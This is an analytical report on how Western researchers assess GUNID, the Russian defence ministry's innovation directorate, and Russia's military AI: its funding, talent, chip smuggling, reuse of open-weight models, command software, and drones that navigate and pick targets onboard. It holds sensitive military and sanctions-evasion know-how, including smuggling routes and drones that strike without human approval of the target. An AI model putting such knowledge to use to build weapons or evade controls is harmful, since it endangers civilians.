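# How Western researchers assess GUNID and Russian military AI

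## What is GUNID, and how do outsiders study it?

GUNID is a main directorate of the Russian Ministry of Defence. It looks for new technology that the armed forces could use, including artificial intelligence (AI), and coordinates the institutes, universities and companies that develop it. The acronym comes from the first words of its Russian name, *Glavnoe upravlenie nauchno-issledovatel'skoi deyatel'nosti i tekhnologicheskogo soprovozhdeniya peredovykh tekhnologii (innovatsionnykh issledovanii)*, which roughly means "main directorate for research and the technological support of advanced technologies (innovative research)". Western analysts usually treat GUNID as one body among many, and most of their conclusions are about Russian military AI as a whole. No outside study seems to be devoted to GUNID alone.

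### What the directorate does

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) contains the standard English description of GUNID. The study was published by CNA, a non-profit US research organisation that works largely for the US Navy and other defence agencies. Its Appendix C covers the main players in Russian defence AI, starting with a five-sentence entry on GUNID. According to the entry, GUNID gathers and sorts information on scientific advances, carries out the ministry's support for innovation, and acts as the main coordinator of contractors for military robots. It also oversees research across the ministry, organises exhibitions and round tables, and picks the AI projects shown at the ministry's yearly ARMY exposition. The entry's only footnote, to a 2019 paper by the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin, supports the sentence about robots, and the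 other claims have no cited source.

In *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), a study of Russian defence AI, Katarzyna Zysk adds that the directorate monitors new technology at home and abroad for possible threats to Russia's security. She puts its network in 2020 at more than 1,200 organisations, including industrial parks, universities and financial institutions. Elsewhere she gives the same figure for the ministry's whole research network, so she may well be using one count for both. Either way, the number of partners indicates how widely the ministry reaches, but not how many projects ended up with troops.

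At least one report describes GUNID's role in a specific choice. In early 2018 the ministry announced a competition for robot designers to develop AI. Samuel Bendett's *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018) reported that the directorate would select the winning designs, with special attention to big data, machine vision (software that interprets images) and machine learning. Bendett wrote in April, before any result, so his article is evidence that GUNID had the authority to choose but doesn't show how the competition turned out.

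### A change of name

English sources use different names for GUNID. Bendett wrote "Main Directorate for Scientific Research and Technological Support of Advanced Technologies", while analysts at Chatham House, a London think tank, write "Research" instead of "Scientific Research". Edmonds and colleagues use "Main Directorate of Research Activities" in one passage.

The ministry has since renamed the office. Zysk calls it the Main Directorate of Innovative Development, or GUIR, and explains in a footnote that it was formerly GUNID. She dates its creation to February 2013 but doesn't say when it was renamed. The change probably came between May 2021, when the CNA study still used the old name, and August 2022, when the Russian state news agency TASS used the new one in *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). It is unclear whether the ministry also changed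 the directorate's staff or duties, but Zysk treats it as one continuous body. In August 2023, TASS still named Alexander Osadchuk as head of the directorate under its new title. The directorate's status after that is uncertain.

Its early history is unclear too. In April 2013, two months after Zysk's founding date, The Moscow Times (2013) reported that the ministry had set up a system for finding breakthrough technologies across the country. The system included headquarters units in Moscow, the ministry's robotics institute and regional centres as far away as Vladivostok. Finding such technologies sounds like GUNID's remit, but the connection between GUNID and this system is an inference.

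### The bodies around it

GUNID's closest tie is to the ERA technopolis, a research town that the ministry opened in 2018. Young officers work there with civilian scientists. In 2019 the ministry made ERA the main hub for military AI research. According to Chatham House, GUNID directly supervises ERA's research and development.

The Advanced Research Foundation is a separate state body that the government set up in October 2012 to pursue experimental military technology. Analysts routinely compare it with DARPA, the Pentagon agency with the same job. In March 2018 it drew up proposals for the ministry to direct military AI toward image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous systems, and support for weapons over their working lives. It also builds test vehicles, such as the Marker ground robot. Rostec is another separate body, a state-owned conglomerate of some 800 enterprises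 and institutes, including Kalashnikov, that makes much of what the armed forces buy. Poor performance by a Rostec weapon is therefore only weak evidence about GUNID, even though it is evidence about Russian military AI.

The AI department's founding date is the hardest to establish. The ministry announced in April 2021 that it intended to create the department. On 31 May Mikhail Osyko, a member of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, told a conference that the department would have its own budget and should be set up by 1 December, TASS reported. He said the ministry would then have a "customer" for AI and a push towards practical application, which he described as missing. The official announcement came only on 17 August 2022, and C4ISRNET's *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022) attributes it to Osadchuk. Zysk nonetheless dates the department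 to 2021. The ministry may have met its deadline and publicised the fact eight months late, or it may have missed the deadline.

It is also unclear whether the department answers to GUNID. The directorate's head announced it, which suggests a close link, but the department has its own chief, Vasily Yelistratov, and the plan gave it its own funding. CNA's analysts, in a follow-up paper also called *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), expected the ministry's existing AI research to report to the new department. If that happened, GUNID may have lost part of its role in AI. It would still have been involved in testing, since Zysk writes that projects approved by the department go on to ERA. Two years later the department was in place and AI had a dedicated budget line, but officials had not given a figure for it, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate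 AI development push* (2024).

Decisions about AI now also involve people well above the directorate. In February 2026 Vladimir Putin appointed the defence minister to a new presidential commission that coordinates federal agencies' AI work, the independent Russian outlet Meduza reported in *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026).

### Who the analysts are

Much of the English-language work comes from CNA's Russia Studies Program. CNA is a federally funded research centre serving the US Department of the Navy, and it produced the 2021 study for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's office for military AI. Bendett, the programme's best-known analyst of drones and AI, is an adviser at CNA. CSIS's profile *Samuel Bendett* also lists him as a subject expert for a US Defense Department information centre. He is also an adjunct senior fellow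 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Zysk is a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, part of Norway's military university college. The Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg published her 2023 study. The observatory belongs to a project, funded by a research centre of the German armed forces, that develops AI for military decisions. Anna Nadibaidze examined Russian thinking about military AI in a January 2022 paper for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank. Kateryna Bondar works on drones and battlefield AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

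Western defence establishments pay for a good deal of this research. Their funding does not obviously push the findings towards alarm, since CNA has mostly been sceptical about Russian progress. The bigger problem is that the circle of researchers is small. Bendett and Zysk both contributed to the Chatham House report *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett and Boulègue, 2021). Zysk takes her basic distinctions from Nadibaidze and from Anya Fink, a co-author of the CNA study. When these writers agree, they have often read the same Russian articles and each other's work.

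### How CNA works from open sources

The CNA team spent about a year on its study. It began by producing a newsletter every two weeks, with more than twenty issues, that tracked Russian AI news and briefly profiled military projects and organisations. The team used the newsletters to work out who cooperated with whom and to find gaps that needed deeper research.

The team then collected Russian-language laws, official statements, product information from industry, professional military journals and conference proceedings. It organised the results into chapters on government, education, private companies, the military and international cooperation. The government chapter is based on official documents, which are plentiful, while the military chapter relies more on Russian news reports. The Russia specialists consulted CNA's own centre for autonomy and AI to assess the reported technologies.

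Edmonds and colleagues warn that many of the people who write and speak about AI in their sources do not necessarily understand the field. They also say that their emphasis is not on technical review. They included a weapon in their list if a source made any mention of AI or autonomy in connection with it. The 2022 follow-up is less rigorous, since CNA presents it as its analysts' reflections, without sourcing.

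This method works well for tracking institutions, because new departments and partnerships produce decrees and press releases. It works much less well for judging performance, because a photograph can show a tank but usually not the software inside a drone. The CNA analysts made this point themselves when they found no sign of AI in Russian operations in Ukraine in 2022. In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Bendett still found it difficult to tell whether the ministry had used AI-enabled weapons.

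Researchers need to take particular care with Russian sources. In a 2021 paper for the NATO Defense College, Fink called Russian media coverage of AI weapons "breathless" and said serious analysis was scarce. She singled out Major General V. M. Burenok as the exception, and Edmonds and colleagues also cite him repeatedly. Burenok used to head the ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, which helps prepare Russia's armament plans, and he remains close to it. His articles are informed, but they are part of an internal debate about what Russia should buy, so they are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it has.

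State media have a simpler bias. The state owns TASS and the defense ministry owns the Zvezda media group, so their stories about intelligent weapons often repeat ministry announcements. GUNID also chooses which AI projects appear at the ARMY exposition. CNA's analysts have used the exposition as a sign of what Russia is developing, so GUNID has partly selected their evidence.

Ukrainian specialists can take apart the drones that come down on their territory, which gives them evidence that Russian newspapers don't provide. But Ukraine is also a party to the war and wants tighter sanctions and more help from its allies. prm.ua's *GUR named 17 Russian scientists working on military technologies* covers a typical release, in which Ukrainian military intelligence identified researchers it linked to weapons work and to the search for substitutes for sanctioned components. Ukraine's descriptions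 of captured parts deserve more weight than its claims about Russian plans, at least until someone outside the war can confirm those claims.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

Four terms are also easy to confuse. Automation means a machine follows steps set in advance, as when a drone flies a programmed route. Autonomy means a machine handles a task, such as steering round an obstacle or choosing a target, without a person directing that step. Machine learning is a way of making software that finds patterns in examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, so that a programmer doesn't have to write the rules by hand. A decision-support system sorts information and suggests options to a commander, who still decides.

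A weapon can have one of these without the others. For example, Edmonds and colleagues class Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Russia is developing, as at least semi-autonomous, but they could not establish what machine learning, if any, it contains. They note that plotting a course across an ocean is a fairly simple problem. In 2019 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, described a decision-support database that compares current deployments of ships and aircraft with those before past wars and raises an alarm when they look alike. The CNA authors also found little on how this system encodes those wars or learns from them.

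Russian military writers distinguish *avtomatizatsiya*, which covers automated, remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, from *intellektualizatsiya*, the addition of machine learning and related techniques. Zysk judges that Russia is further along with *avtomatizatsiya*, which goes back to Soviet times. In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) writes that the defence ministry regards AI as a decision-making tool and that its guiding approach is to keep a human in the loop.

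The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is much less firm. Edmonds and colleagues use a US Defense Department directive for comparison. Under that directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human input once activated, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that a person has selected. The CNA researchers found no equally clear set of official definitions in Russia. The Russian military encyclopedia has an entry for a "robotic system", which may act alone or with an operator and may be armed or unarmed. Its most typical form is an uncrewed vehicle with "elements of artificial intelligence". A remotely driven mine-clearer and a machine that picks its own targets could both fit that description.

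## How far do money, skilled people and access to chips limit Russia?

Shortages of money, skilled people and chips have kept Russia from competing to build the most advanced AI models, but have done much less to keep AI out of its drones. It is unclear how far these shortages affect GUNID itself, because its budget, staff numbers and purchases do not appear to be public.

### Money

In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues described an AI sector that was underfunded and relied too heavily on state money. State-owned companies such as Rostec and the bank Sber led much of the work, and public funding was replacing private money in new ventures. They quote an analyst at the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economics institute, who warned that subsidised companies would seek more subsidies instead of becoming more efficient. Others in Russia feared that reliance on federal money discouraged initiative and technical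 risk-taking. In surveys, 72% of large companies used state support, compared with 42% of small ones, and 39% of start-ups were disappointed with it.

Zysk adds that officials are more likely to choose projects on political grounds than on merit, so good ideas can go unfunded. She also sees a benefit in state control, because backing from the top helped overcome the military's resistance to change. Her criticism of how projects are chosen should apply to GUNID, which has had the job of picking winning designs, but it is a general argument about Russian innovation.

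Zysk writes that the finances of military technology programmes are usually classified. AI is also part of almost all of these programmes, so its share is hard to separate. She reports an official figure that GUNID had "accompanied" more than 500 projects by September 2022, with 222 of them due for completion that year. The figure doesn't include the projects' costs, so it is a poor guide to GUNID's resources.

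The available figures cover only related subjects. Most come from Zysk, and a CNA newsletter (2021) adds figures for planned subsidies. The comparison with China originated at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, a leading AI university.

| Amount | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8bn roubles (about €90m) | 2013 | Whole budget of the Advanced Research Foundation | Zysk |
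| 124.8bn roubles, cut to 27.7bn | Four years; cut reported August 2020 | Federal project supporting the national AI strategy | Zysk |
| 56.8bn roubles | Four years, to 2024 | State money in the 2019 AI roadmap | Zysk |
| 16.5bn roubles | 2021–2023 | Planned federal subsidies for AI development | CNA |
| 24.6bn roubles | Seven years, to 2030 | State money in the 2022 AI roadmap | Zysk |
| $3.8bn | 2022 | Whole budget of DARPA in the US | Zysk |
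| 350 times Russia's level | Reported April 2021 | Chinese investment in AI | Edmonds and colleagues |

None of these rows is a figure for military AI. DARPA's 2022 budget was about 40 times the Advanced Research Foundation's 2013 budget, which gives a rough sense of scale, but both agencies fund plenty besides AI. The Chinese ratio is harder to use because Edmonds and colleagues took it from a Russian newspaper and don't specify whether it includes private investment. The institute that produced the ratio receives state money for AI, so it had a reason to stress the gap.

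The two roadmaps are better evidence of a trend. Planned state funding averages about 14 billion roubles a year in the first and 3.5 billion in the second, a cut that Zysk links to sanctions. Planned funding from outside the state budget also fell, from 334 billion roubles to 111 billion. Russia.Post, an online journal on Russian affairs, reports a steeper fall in outside funding, from 160 billion to 14 billion. Zysk gives the same two figures for the expected size of the AI technology market, so one of the two sources has probably mislabelled them.

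Even so, the roadmaps are largely civilian plans, and military spending could have risen while they shrank. Russia.Post concluded in June 2025 that AI development had moved onto a war footing, not stopped. In *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* (2026), the Kyiv-based military analyst Leonid Sokolov reports that the Russian government finalised a new armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 in December 2025. The programme calls for AI in nuclear forces, air defence, command systems and uncrewed vehicles, but the share of its funding that will go to AI is unknown.

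### People

Estimates of Russia's shortage of skilled people before the war were large and imprecise. Edmonds and colleagues cite a senior official at the digital ministry who put the shortage of IT workers at between 500,000 and 1 million. For AI alone, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, counted only 6,000 to 6,500 developers in Russia, while the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology counted 16,000 active AI researchers in 2019. Both counts could be right, since many researchers never build a working product.

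The invasion made it harder for Russia to keep skilled people and foreign research partners. In their 2022 follow-up, Edmonds and colleagues wrote that tax exemptions and cheap mortgages had failed to keep IT specialists at home. Officials and companies were considering bringing back a Soviet rule that required graduates with state-funded places to work for three years at an assigned organisation. Universities had lost foreign lecturers, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Samsung had withdrawn from joint work, and Huawei had sharply reduced its research cooperation. Days after CNA approved the paper, Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation, and more specialists left.

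Isolation has also made it harder for the people who stayed to keep up. KCSI, an intelligence research centre at King's College London, points out that Western researchers increasingly avoid Russian institutions. The Russian state treats scientific contact with foreigners as a way to spy and has jailed scientists on fabricated charges.

It is much less clear how much any of this hurt the military. Nobody seems to know how many of the people who left had worked on weapons, and staff at closed defence institutes probably found it harder to leave than programmers at an internet company. The ministry can also, to some extent, use conscripts instead of hiring, which is cheap, but they don't replace experienced machine-learning engineers. Since 2013 it has put conscripts into special research units, and by 2022 eight of these were working at ERA, the research town whose projects GUNID supervises.

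More recently the ministry has begun to involve teenagers. In November 2025 it held its first "All-Army AI Festival" at a military school, where cadets showed a system that searches Telegram channels for supposed terrorist threats. Sokolov sees the event as part of an effort to raise a loyal generation of military engineers. If so, the effort will take years to produce results.

### The forecasts of 2022

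Seven weeks into the invasion, Bendett (2022) judged in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* that sanctions and emigration had already had a massive impact on the high-tech economy, and that the effects might last for years. In September, Edmonds and colleagues called the outlook for Russian progress in AI and autonomy "bleak" in the follow-up.

The CNA paper also predicted that Russia's private AI sector would contract and depend more on the state and large corporations, with China supplying some of what the West no longer would. It described any prospect of a commercial or academic AI sector to match those of the US or China as "greatly delayed". It predicted that sanctions would have a lasting effect on Russia's ability to develop and field military AI and uncrewed systems.

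The civilian predictions have held up well. RFE/RL (2025), the US-funded broadcaster, was still blaming Russia's faltering AI ambitions on lost talent and hardware, along with ideological restrictions. According to Sokolov, a government AI office linked to Moscow's Higher School of Economics put Russia three to five years behind the US and China in generative AI. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) reports that Russian industry leaders claimed a lag of only about six months. The longer estimate deserves more weight, because the office had no obvious reason to make Russia look bad and the companies had products to sell. The two may also have been measuring different things, since a company that adapts a recent Chinese model can offer something fairly up to date without being able to train an equivalent.

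The predictions were less accurate about the armed forces. By May 2024, in his report for CNAS, Bendett took the milder view that the war and sanctions were constraining Russian AI "to a certain extent". He expected Russia to trail the US and China in the near to medium term but to keep capabilities that would cause the West serious trouble. In 2026 Sokolov went further, arguing that sanctions had made Russia lose the wider AI race but had not stopped it from fielding AI-enabled weapons that matter in Ukraine. The "bleak" forecast was therefore about right for Russian companies that wanted to train large models, but too pessimistic for engineers fitting foreign parts to drones.

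### How restricted chips reach Russia

Before 2022, Yandex and Sber bought processors, networking equipment and storage for their supercomputers off the shelf from foreign suppliers, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military*. Then Nvidia, the main maker of AI processors, suspended sales to Russia, and Western governments tightened export controls.

Russia can't make up the difference at home. Its industrial plan aims for 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a standard that dates from 2011, while leading AI developers use 3-nanometre chips. Chips with smaller numbers can generally do more computing in the same space and with the same power. Companies in the Rostec group do make simpler chips, infrared cameras and radar sensors for drones. A Chatham House study of the Russian arms industry as a whole (2025) also found that domestic production couldn't fully meet the country's needs.

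Smuggling makes up part of the shortage. A front company in a third country buys the parts as if for its own use, then ships them to a Russian customer. The parts arrive late and cost more, because each intermediary wants a margin and the route may have to change when a government blacklists one of the companies.

In December 2025 a Russian manufacturer, Delta Computers, unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov found from its datasheet that the machine uses Intel processors and has room for up to 20 Nvidia H200s, advanced AI chips that suppliers may not export to Russia. The company's founder had admitted earlier that year that "for now, we are on foreign chips". The datasheet does not show how many of these machines the company has managed to build.

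Import figures suggest that chip smuggling falls well short of replacing Russia's prewar imports. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russian imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. The true fall was probably smaller, since the figure leaves out some shipments through third countries.

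Kontur, a Ukrainian think tank, published the most detailed recent account of the industry, *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, in October 2026. It identified 106 companies and institutions and sorted them into six groups by what they do. The group most relevant to the war consists of 34 that develop AI for drones, ground robots and weapons. Another 12 are universities and research institutes working on military AI. In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues had found little direct cooperation between civilian institutions and the ministry, so the war seems to have drawn more of them in, although the two studies used different counting methods. Kontur also lists ERA among the state funds and accelerators through which money reaches the industry. This links the industry to GUNID's network but doesn't show how large a role the directorate itself plays.

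According to Kontur, about $4 billion of export-controlled chips has reached Russia since 2022, from more than 6,000 companies. That figure covers controlled chips of all kinds, so it doesn't measure spending on AI. In 2023 about 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports passed through China. In 2024 more than $416 million of computer equipment and servers came through India. Sanctioned microelectronics cost twice their pre-war price, and delays have forced Russia to make simpler substitutes for some items.

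Kontur found that 38 of the 106 organisations were under no sanctions anywhere and another 27 were sanctioned in only one jurisdiction. Only nine were sanctioned by all four of Ukraine, the US, the EU and the UK. Of the 34 developers of AI for drones, robots and weapons, 15 were under no sanctions, many of them private firms that appeared or changed direction during the war. An unsanctioned firm still can't legally import an advanced Nvidia chip, because the export controls cover Russia as a country, but it should find it easier than a sanctioned firm would to pay foreign suppliers and sign contracts abroad.

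Kontur's totals by country should be treated with some caution. The chart in its web summary shows 50 organisations under Ukrainian sanctions, 42 under US, 31 under EU and 9 under UK sanctions, but the text gives 58, 44, 33 and 10. The other totals are compatible with either set, so it is unclear from them which is right. Kontur also campaigns for wider sanctions, so it has a stake in the result. Neither problem affects the broad finding that the sanctions lists lag well behind the industry.

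### Why sanctions bite unevenly

Large AI models need far more computing power than small drones do. Training sets a model's internal values by running it on a huge number of examples and correcting it slightly each time. For a large language model, this can occupy thousands of advanced processors, linked by fast connections, for weeks. A developer needs many matching chips at once, so smuggling them in by the suitcase or crate is a poor way to get them.

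Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. A model that only recognises vehicles is also small, so engineers can train it on modest equipment, especially if they start from a public version. Sokolov reports that the Russian V2U drone navigates without satellite signals using a single Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module small enough to hold in one hand. Nvidia sells such modules for robots and other commercial machines, so they are easier to divert than data-centre chips.

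Production volume could still become a problem. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes a Russian target of 130,000 large uncrewed aircraft a year. Equipping each with an onboard computer, at an assumed price of $1,000, would cost $130 million a year. Russia could afford that, judging by the $4 billion of chips it has already obtained, but its factories would depend on a steady supply of foreign parts.

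The same CSIS report cites a Russian target of one exaflop of computing power, or a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030. If that refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, about a thousand Nvidia H200 chips would reach it in theory. Leading US developers already run clusters many times that size.

Analysts disagree about how much limited computing power matters for military AI. Russia.Post says it is "not so important" and that Russia is competitive in the field. Andrey Zubarev, an analyst at Russia's Gaidar Institute, is more pessimistic (2026). He warns of a shortage of computing infrastructure and a dependence on foreign chips. Russian law also requires domestic "trusted models" in critical systems, which restricts imports before local developers can replace them. Zubarev sees a risk of a systemic lag in military AI. Russia.Post is more convincing on drones, which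 need little computing. Zubarev's warning probably applies more to command software, which may have to process reports from a whole front on large servers.

### Borrowed models

Russia can avoid much of the cost of training by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained values so that anyone can download and adapt them. CSIS finds that Russia builds both government and military applications on Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. One example is Svod, a Russian system that combines battlefield information into one picture. It runs on a Russian operating system for the sake of technological sovereignty, but developers have adapted Mistral and Llama to read its intelligence reports, according to Asia Times. It finds targets in images with YOLO, a widely used object-detection framework. All of this runs on isolated servers, so the original developers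 can't switch it off.

Civilian customers are making similar choices. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models handled only 54% of the text processed on its business AI platform in the first half of 2026. Qwen and DeepSeek together handled about 35%, and an open model from the US company OpenAI handled 7.5%.

Some Russian users also use American technology directly for military work. In September, Tucker (2026) reported in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* that Russia was using US-built AI for drones, hacking tools and fake news, and that the Trump administration was not acting on AI companies' warnings. In November, Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine*, cited a report by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. It described Russian operators handing entire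 espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. "Operators" could mean state employees, contractors or freelancers, so this is not evidence about GUNID. But it shows a weakness in chip controls, because someone who rents a model over the internet does not need to own the processors, although the provider can close the account if it notices the misuse.

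This borrowing fits poorly with official policy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Technological Sovereignty, and Internet Control* (2026), an issue of the Russian Analytical Digest by Ryzhova and Nadibaidze, Nadibaidze stresses the conflict between Russia's pursuit of independence in military AI and its reliance on foreign hardware. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* is harsher. It argues that import substitution has redirected Russia's dependence without ending it, and that hardware sovereignty is impossible without a capable chip industry. In November 2025 Putin said that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable". In May 2026 Sberbank, which leads much of Russia's AI effort, said it was looking for Chinese chips to run its GigaChat model.

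## Do Russia's AI capabilities match its claims?

Russia's claims are best supported for drones, where AI now handles some navigation and targeting, and least supported for software that advises commanders. Little of the evidence is about GUNID itself, which is linked to it mainly through ERA and the ministry institutes whose research GUNID oversees.

### Claims and early findings

Many official claims are hard to test. In August 2024, the head of the defence ministry's AI department said that Russia leads in some respects. That could easily be true, since a country can lead in one narrow use of AI and trail in most others. The ministry made a more specific claim in July 2026, when it announced an AI adviser for command staffs, built on a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots).

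In June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that AI was being introduced into air defence and that results were due by November, according to BFM.ru's *Белоусов* (2026). It is unclear whether the ministry met that deadline. Outsiders would struggle to check, because better software and extra guns would both increase the number of drones shot down.

Outside researchers initially rated Russia's AI capabilities low. In 2021, Edmonds and colleagues saw no ability in Russia to build the fully autonomous vehicles it was planning. In September 2022, they found no evidence in open sources that Russia was using AI in Ukraine, but noted that such use is hard to detect.

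In a May 2024 report for CNAS, Bendett wrote that Russia's military was adding AI to aerial drones, some ground robots and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Better evidence has emerged since 2025, when Ukrainian specialists began recovering drones with capable onboard computers.

### Command systems

Kateryna Bondar's 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, is the most detailed outside account of Russian command software. She drew on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels. She warns that public information gives only a limited view of how much AI the command systems contain.

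Since the early 2000s the ministry has been trying to build one digital network that links sensors, commanders and weapons, but it still doesn't have a complete version that works for front-line units. Bondar attributes this more to organisation than to technology. The old state institutes are good at missiles and electronic warfare, but they lack the people and methods for modern software. They still collect requirements largely through paper questionnaires, and several bodies share responsibility for data without clear rules about who owns it. Her criticism covers the ministry's institutes in general, so it applies to GUNID only indirectly.

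Progress on AI itself has been uneven. Russian specialists rate their technology on a nine-point readiness scale, where 1 means basic research and 9 means a system proven in use. They rate processing images, sound and other sensor data at 6 to 9, and analyzing text at 1 to 3. These are self-assessments, not independent tests. The low rating is more believable, since the specialists had little reason to understate their progress. The high rating covers everything from a tested prototype to a proven weapon, so it doesn't show how well any particular system works.

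The gap makes sense because checking whether a picture contains a tank is a simpler task than interpreting military orders, which requires software to work out context and intent. The war also supplies plenty of footage to learn from. Still, staffs could use help with orders and other documents. Bondar cites an analysis in which commanders spent over 55% of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents, but she found no certified military tools for this work in operational use.

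The ministry announced its language-model adviser in the same year that CSIS reported Russian text analysis to be at an early experimental stage. The announcement could still be genuine. Bondar expected the military to adapt commercial models, and Asia Times has described developers doing this for intelligence reports. But adapting a model is much easier than giving staffs a tool they can trust with classified plans. Until users or outside testers describe the adviser in use, it is safer to treat it as a prototype.

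Russian military writers want AI to forecast how far and how fast an attack would advance and what losses it would incur, and then to suggest options. On paper, the commander remains responsible for choosing among them, but such rules don't show how often a hurried officer would overrule the software.

Svod is decision-support software that combines battlefield information into one picture, meant to let a commander see what is happening and decide what to attack. Belousov announced it in August 2025. Officials said work had begun in 2024 and field trials would start in autumn 2025, followed by mass production.

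Bondar is unsure whether Svod is new or a reworking of older projects. Its closest predecessor, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, reportedly took part in a 2016 exercise and went into production by 2018. In the field, it had unreliable data links, worked inconsistently across units and performed poorly under jamming. Svod has to solve the same problems, and its announcement is not evidence that it has.

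A less ambitious program, Glaz/Groza, has a better record. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, and the software works out its coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet. The tablet calculates the gun settings, and an officer sends them to the crew. The operator then marks where the shell landed so that the software can correct the aim. According to Bondar, this cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to minutes, and drone and artillery units were using the program routinely by August 2025. Its developer is unknown, but she places it among the tools that came from civilian and volunteer engineers. As she describes it, most of this is automation based on standard firing tables, so faster Russian artillery is poor evidence of AI.

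The clearest link between these findings and GUNID is Platform-GNS, a set of tools for training image-recognition software. Developers at ERA use it, and defence companies and ministry organisations can get it for free. This gives GUNID's network a practical way to make recognition software, but doesn't show how much of that software has reached weapons.

The ministry is also collecting more data to train such software. In 2025 Belousov ordered a database of the damage done by drones. A ministry video from that August showed a system that links each recording to its operator's personal number, which makes it harder to falsify results. Bondar thinks the video was probably partly propaganda but still a useful guide to what the military is working on.

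### Drones

Bondar's April 2026 study of drones, also for CSIS, describes a gradual move towards autonomy in which engineers automate one narrow task at a time. The tasks in a drone attack include choosing where to attack, getting the drone there, picking a target and steering the drone into it. Onboard AI often takes over the final approach first, because jamming can cut the radio link when the pilot most needs it. Software can also help the drone navigate without satellite signals by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground.

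The biggest change comes when the software also picks the target. A person still decides whether to launch the drone, where to send it and what kinds of object it should look for, but no longer approves the particular object it hits.

| Task | Piloted drone | Molniya with basic homing | Drones used in Zaporizhzhia, as Ukrainian investigators describe them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to attack | Person | Person | Person |
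| Finding the way | Person | Person | Onboard computer |
| Picking the exact target | Person | Person | Onboard computer |
| Final approach | Person | Onboard computer | Onboard computer |

In the study, the gap between claims and results is widest at Kronshtadt, a drone maker that relies on government contracts. In 2021 it promoted AI that would help operators of its large Orion drone, and a "swarm" in which one aircraft would direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Ukrainian specialists who took Orions apart found many commercial US components, but not the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs. Bondar found no evidence that the swarm had been deployed. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

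ZALA Aero, a dual-use firm linked to Kalashnikov, has done better. Its civilian drones monitor energy facilities and look for fires, which gives it far more images and flying time than a purely military programme would have. ZALA also makes the Lancet loitering munition. One Lancet operator said he could switch on a feature called "Ira" for the last part of an attack. ZALA's civilian drones run software called IRRA, so Bondar infers that the two are the same. The inference is plausible, but it depends heavily on one interview and a similar name.

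ZALA's claims need checking too. The company has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the final approach. The hits may be real, but they aren't good evidence of autonomy.

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone that civilian engineers and volunteers first built in garages. The state later paid for mass production. Its operator locks on to a target, and if the radio link fails, the onboard software keeps following it as a moving, high-contrast shape. The basic version cannot tell a tank from a truck. CSIS gives its initial cost as about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet, and reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against some 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced version now has AI. Although this AI is very simple, the Molniya is the strongest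 evidence that Russia uses AI on a large scale.

Russia has also become quicker at spreading what works. In August 2024 the ministry set up Rubicon, a drone unit that doubles as a training centre. Its instructors fight at the front and open schools there, and Ukrainian units noticed abrupt improvements in Russian drone tactics. Training elsewhere is much weaker, and some contract soldiers get only three weeks of it before combat.

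These findings raise doubts about how well GUNID spots promising technology, which is part of its job. The Molniya came from outside that system and proved itself in combat before the state funded it. However, Bondar's account doesn't identify the office that chose to fund it, so GUNID may have played some part.

The most advanced drone in the study is the V2U. Bondar writes that Russia has "likely" used it in a fully autonomous mode. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have intervened. Those recovered in October and November had no modems but carried computers powerful enough to recognise targets.

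Bondar's most striking example is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She treats this as a group decision by the drones, but the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a person might have redirected the group. She is more cautious about how the drones coordinate, and says she can't confirm whether they recognise one another by their wing markings.

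### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48.

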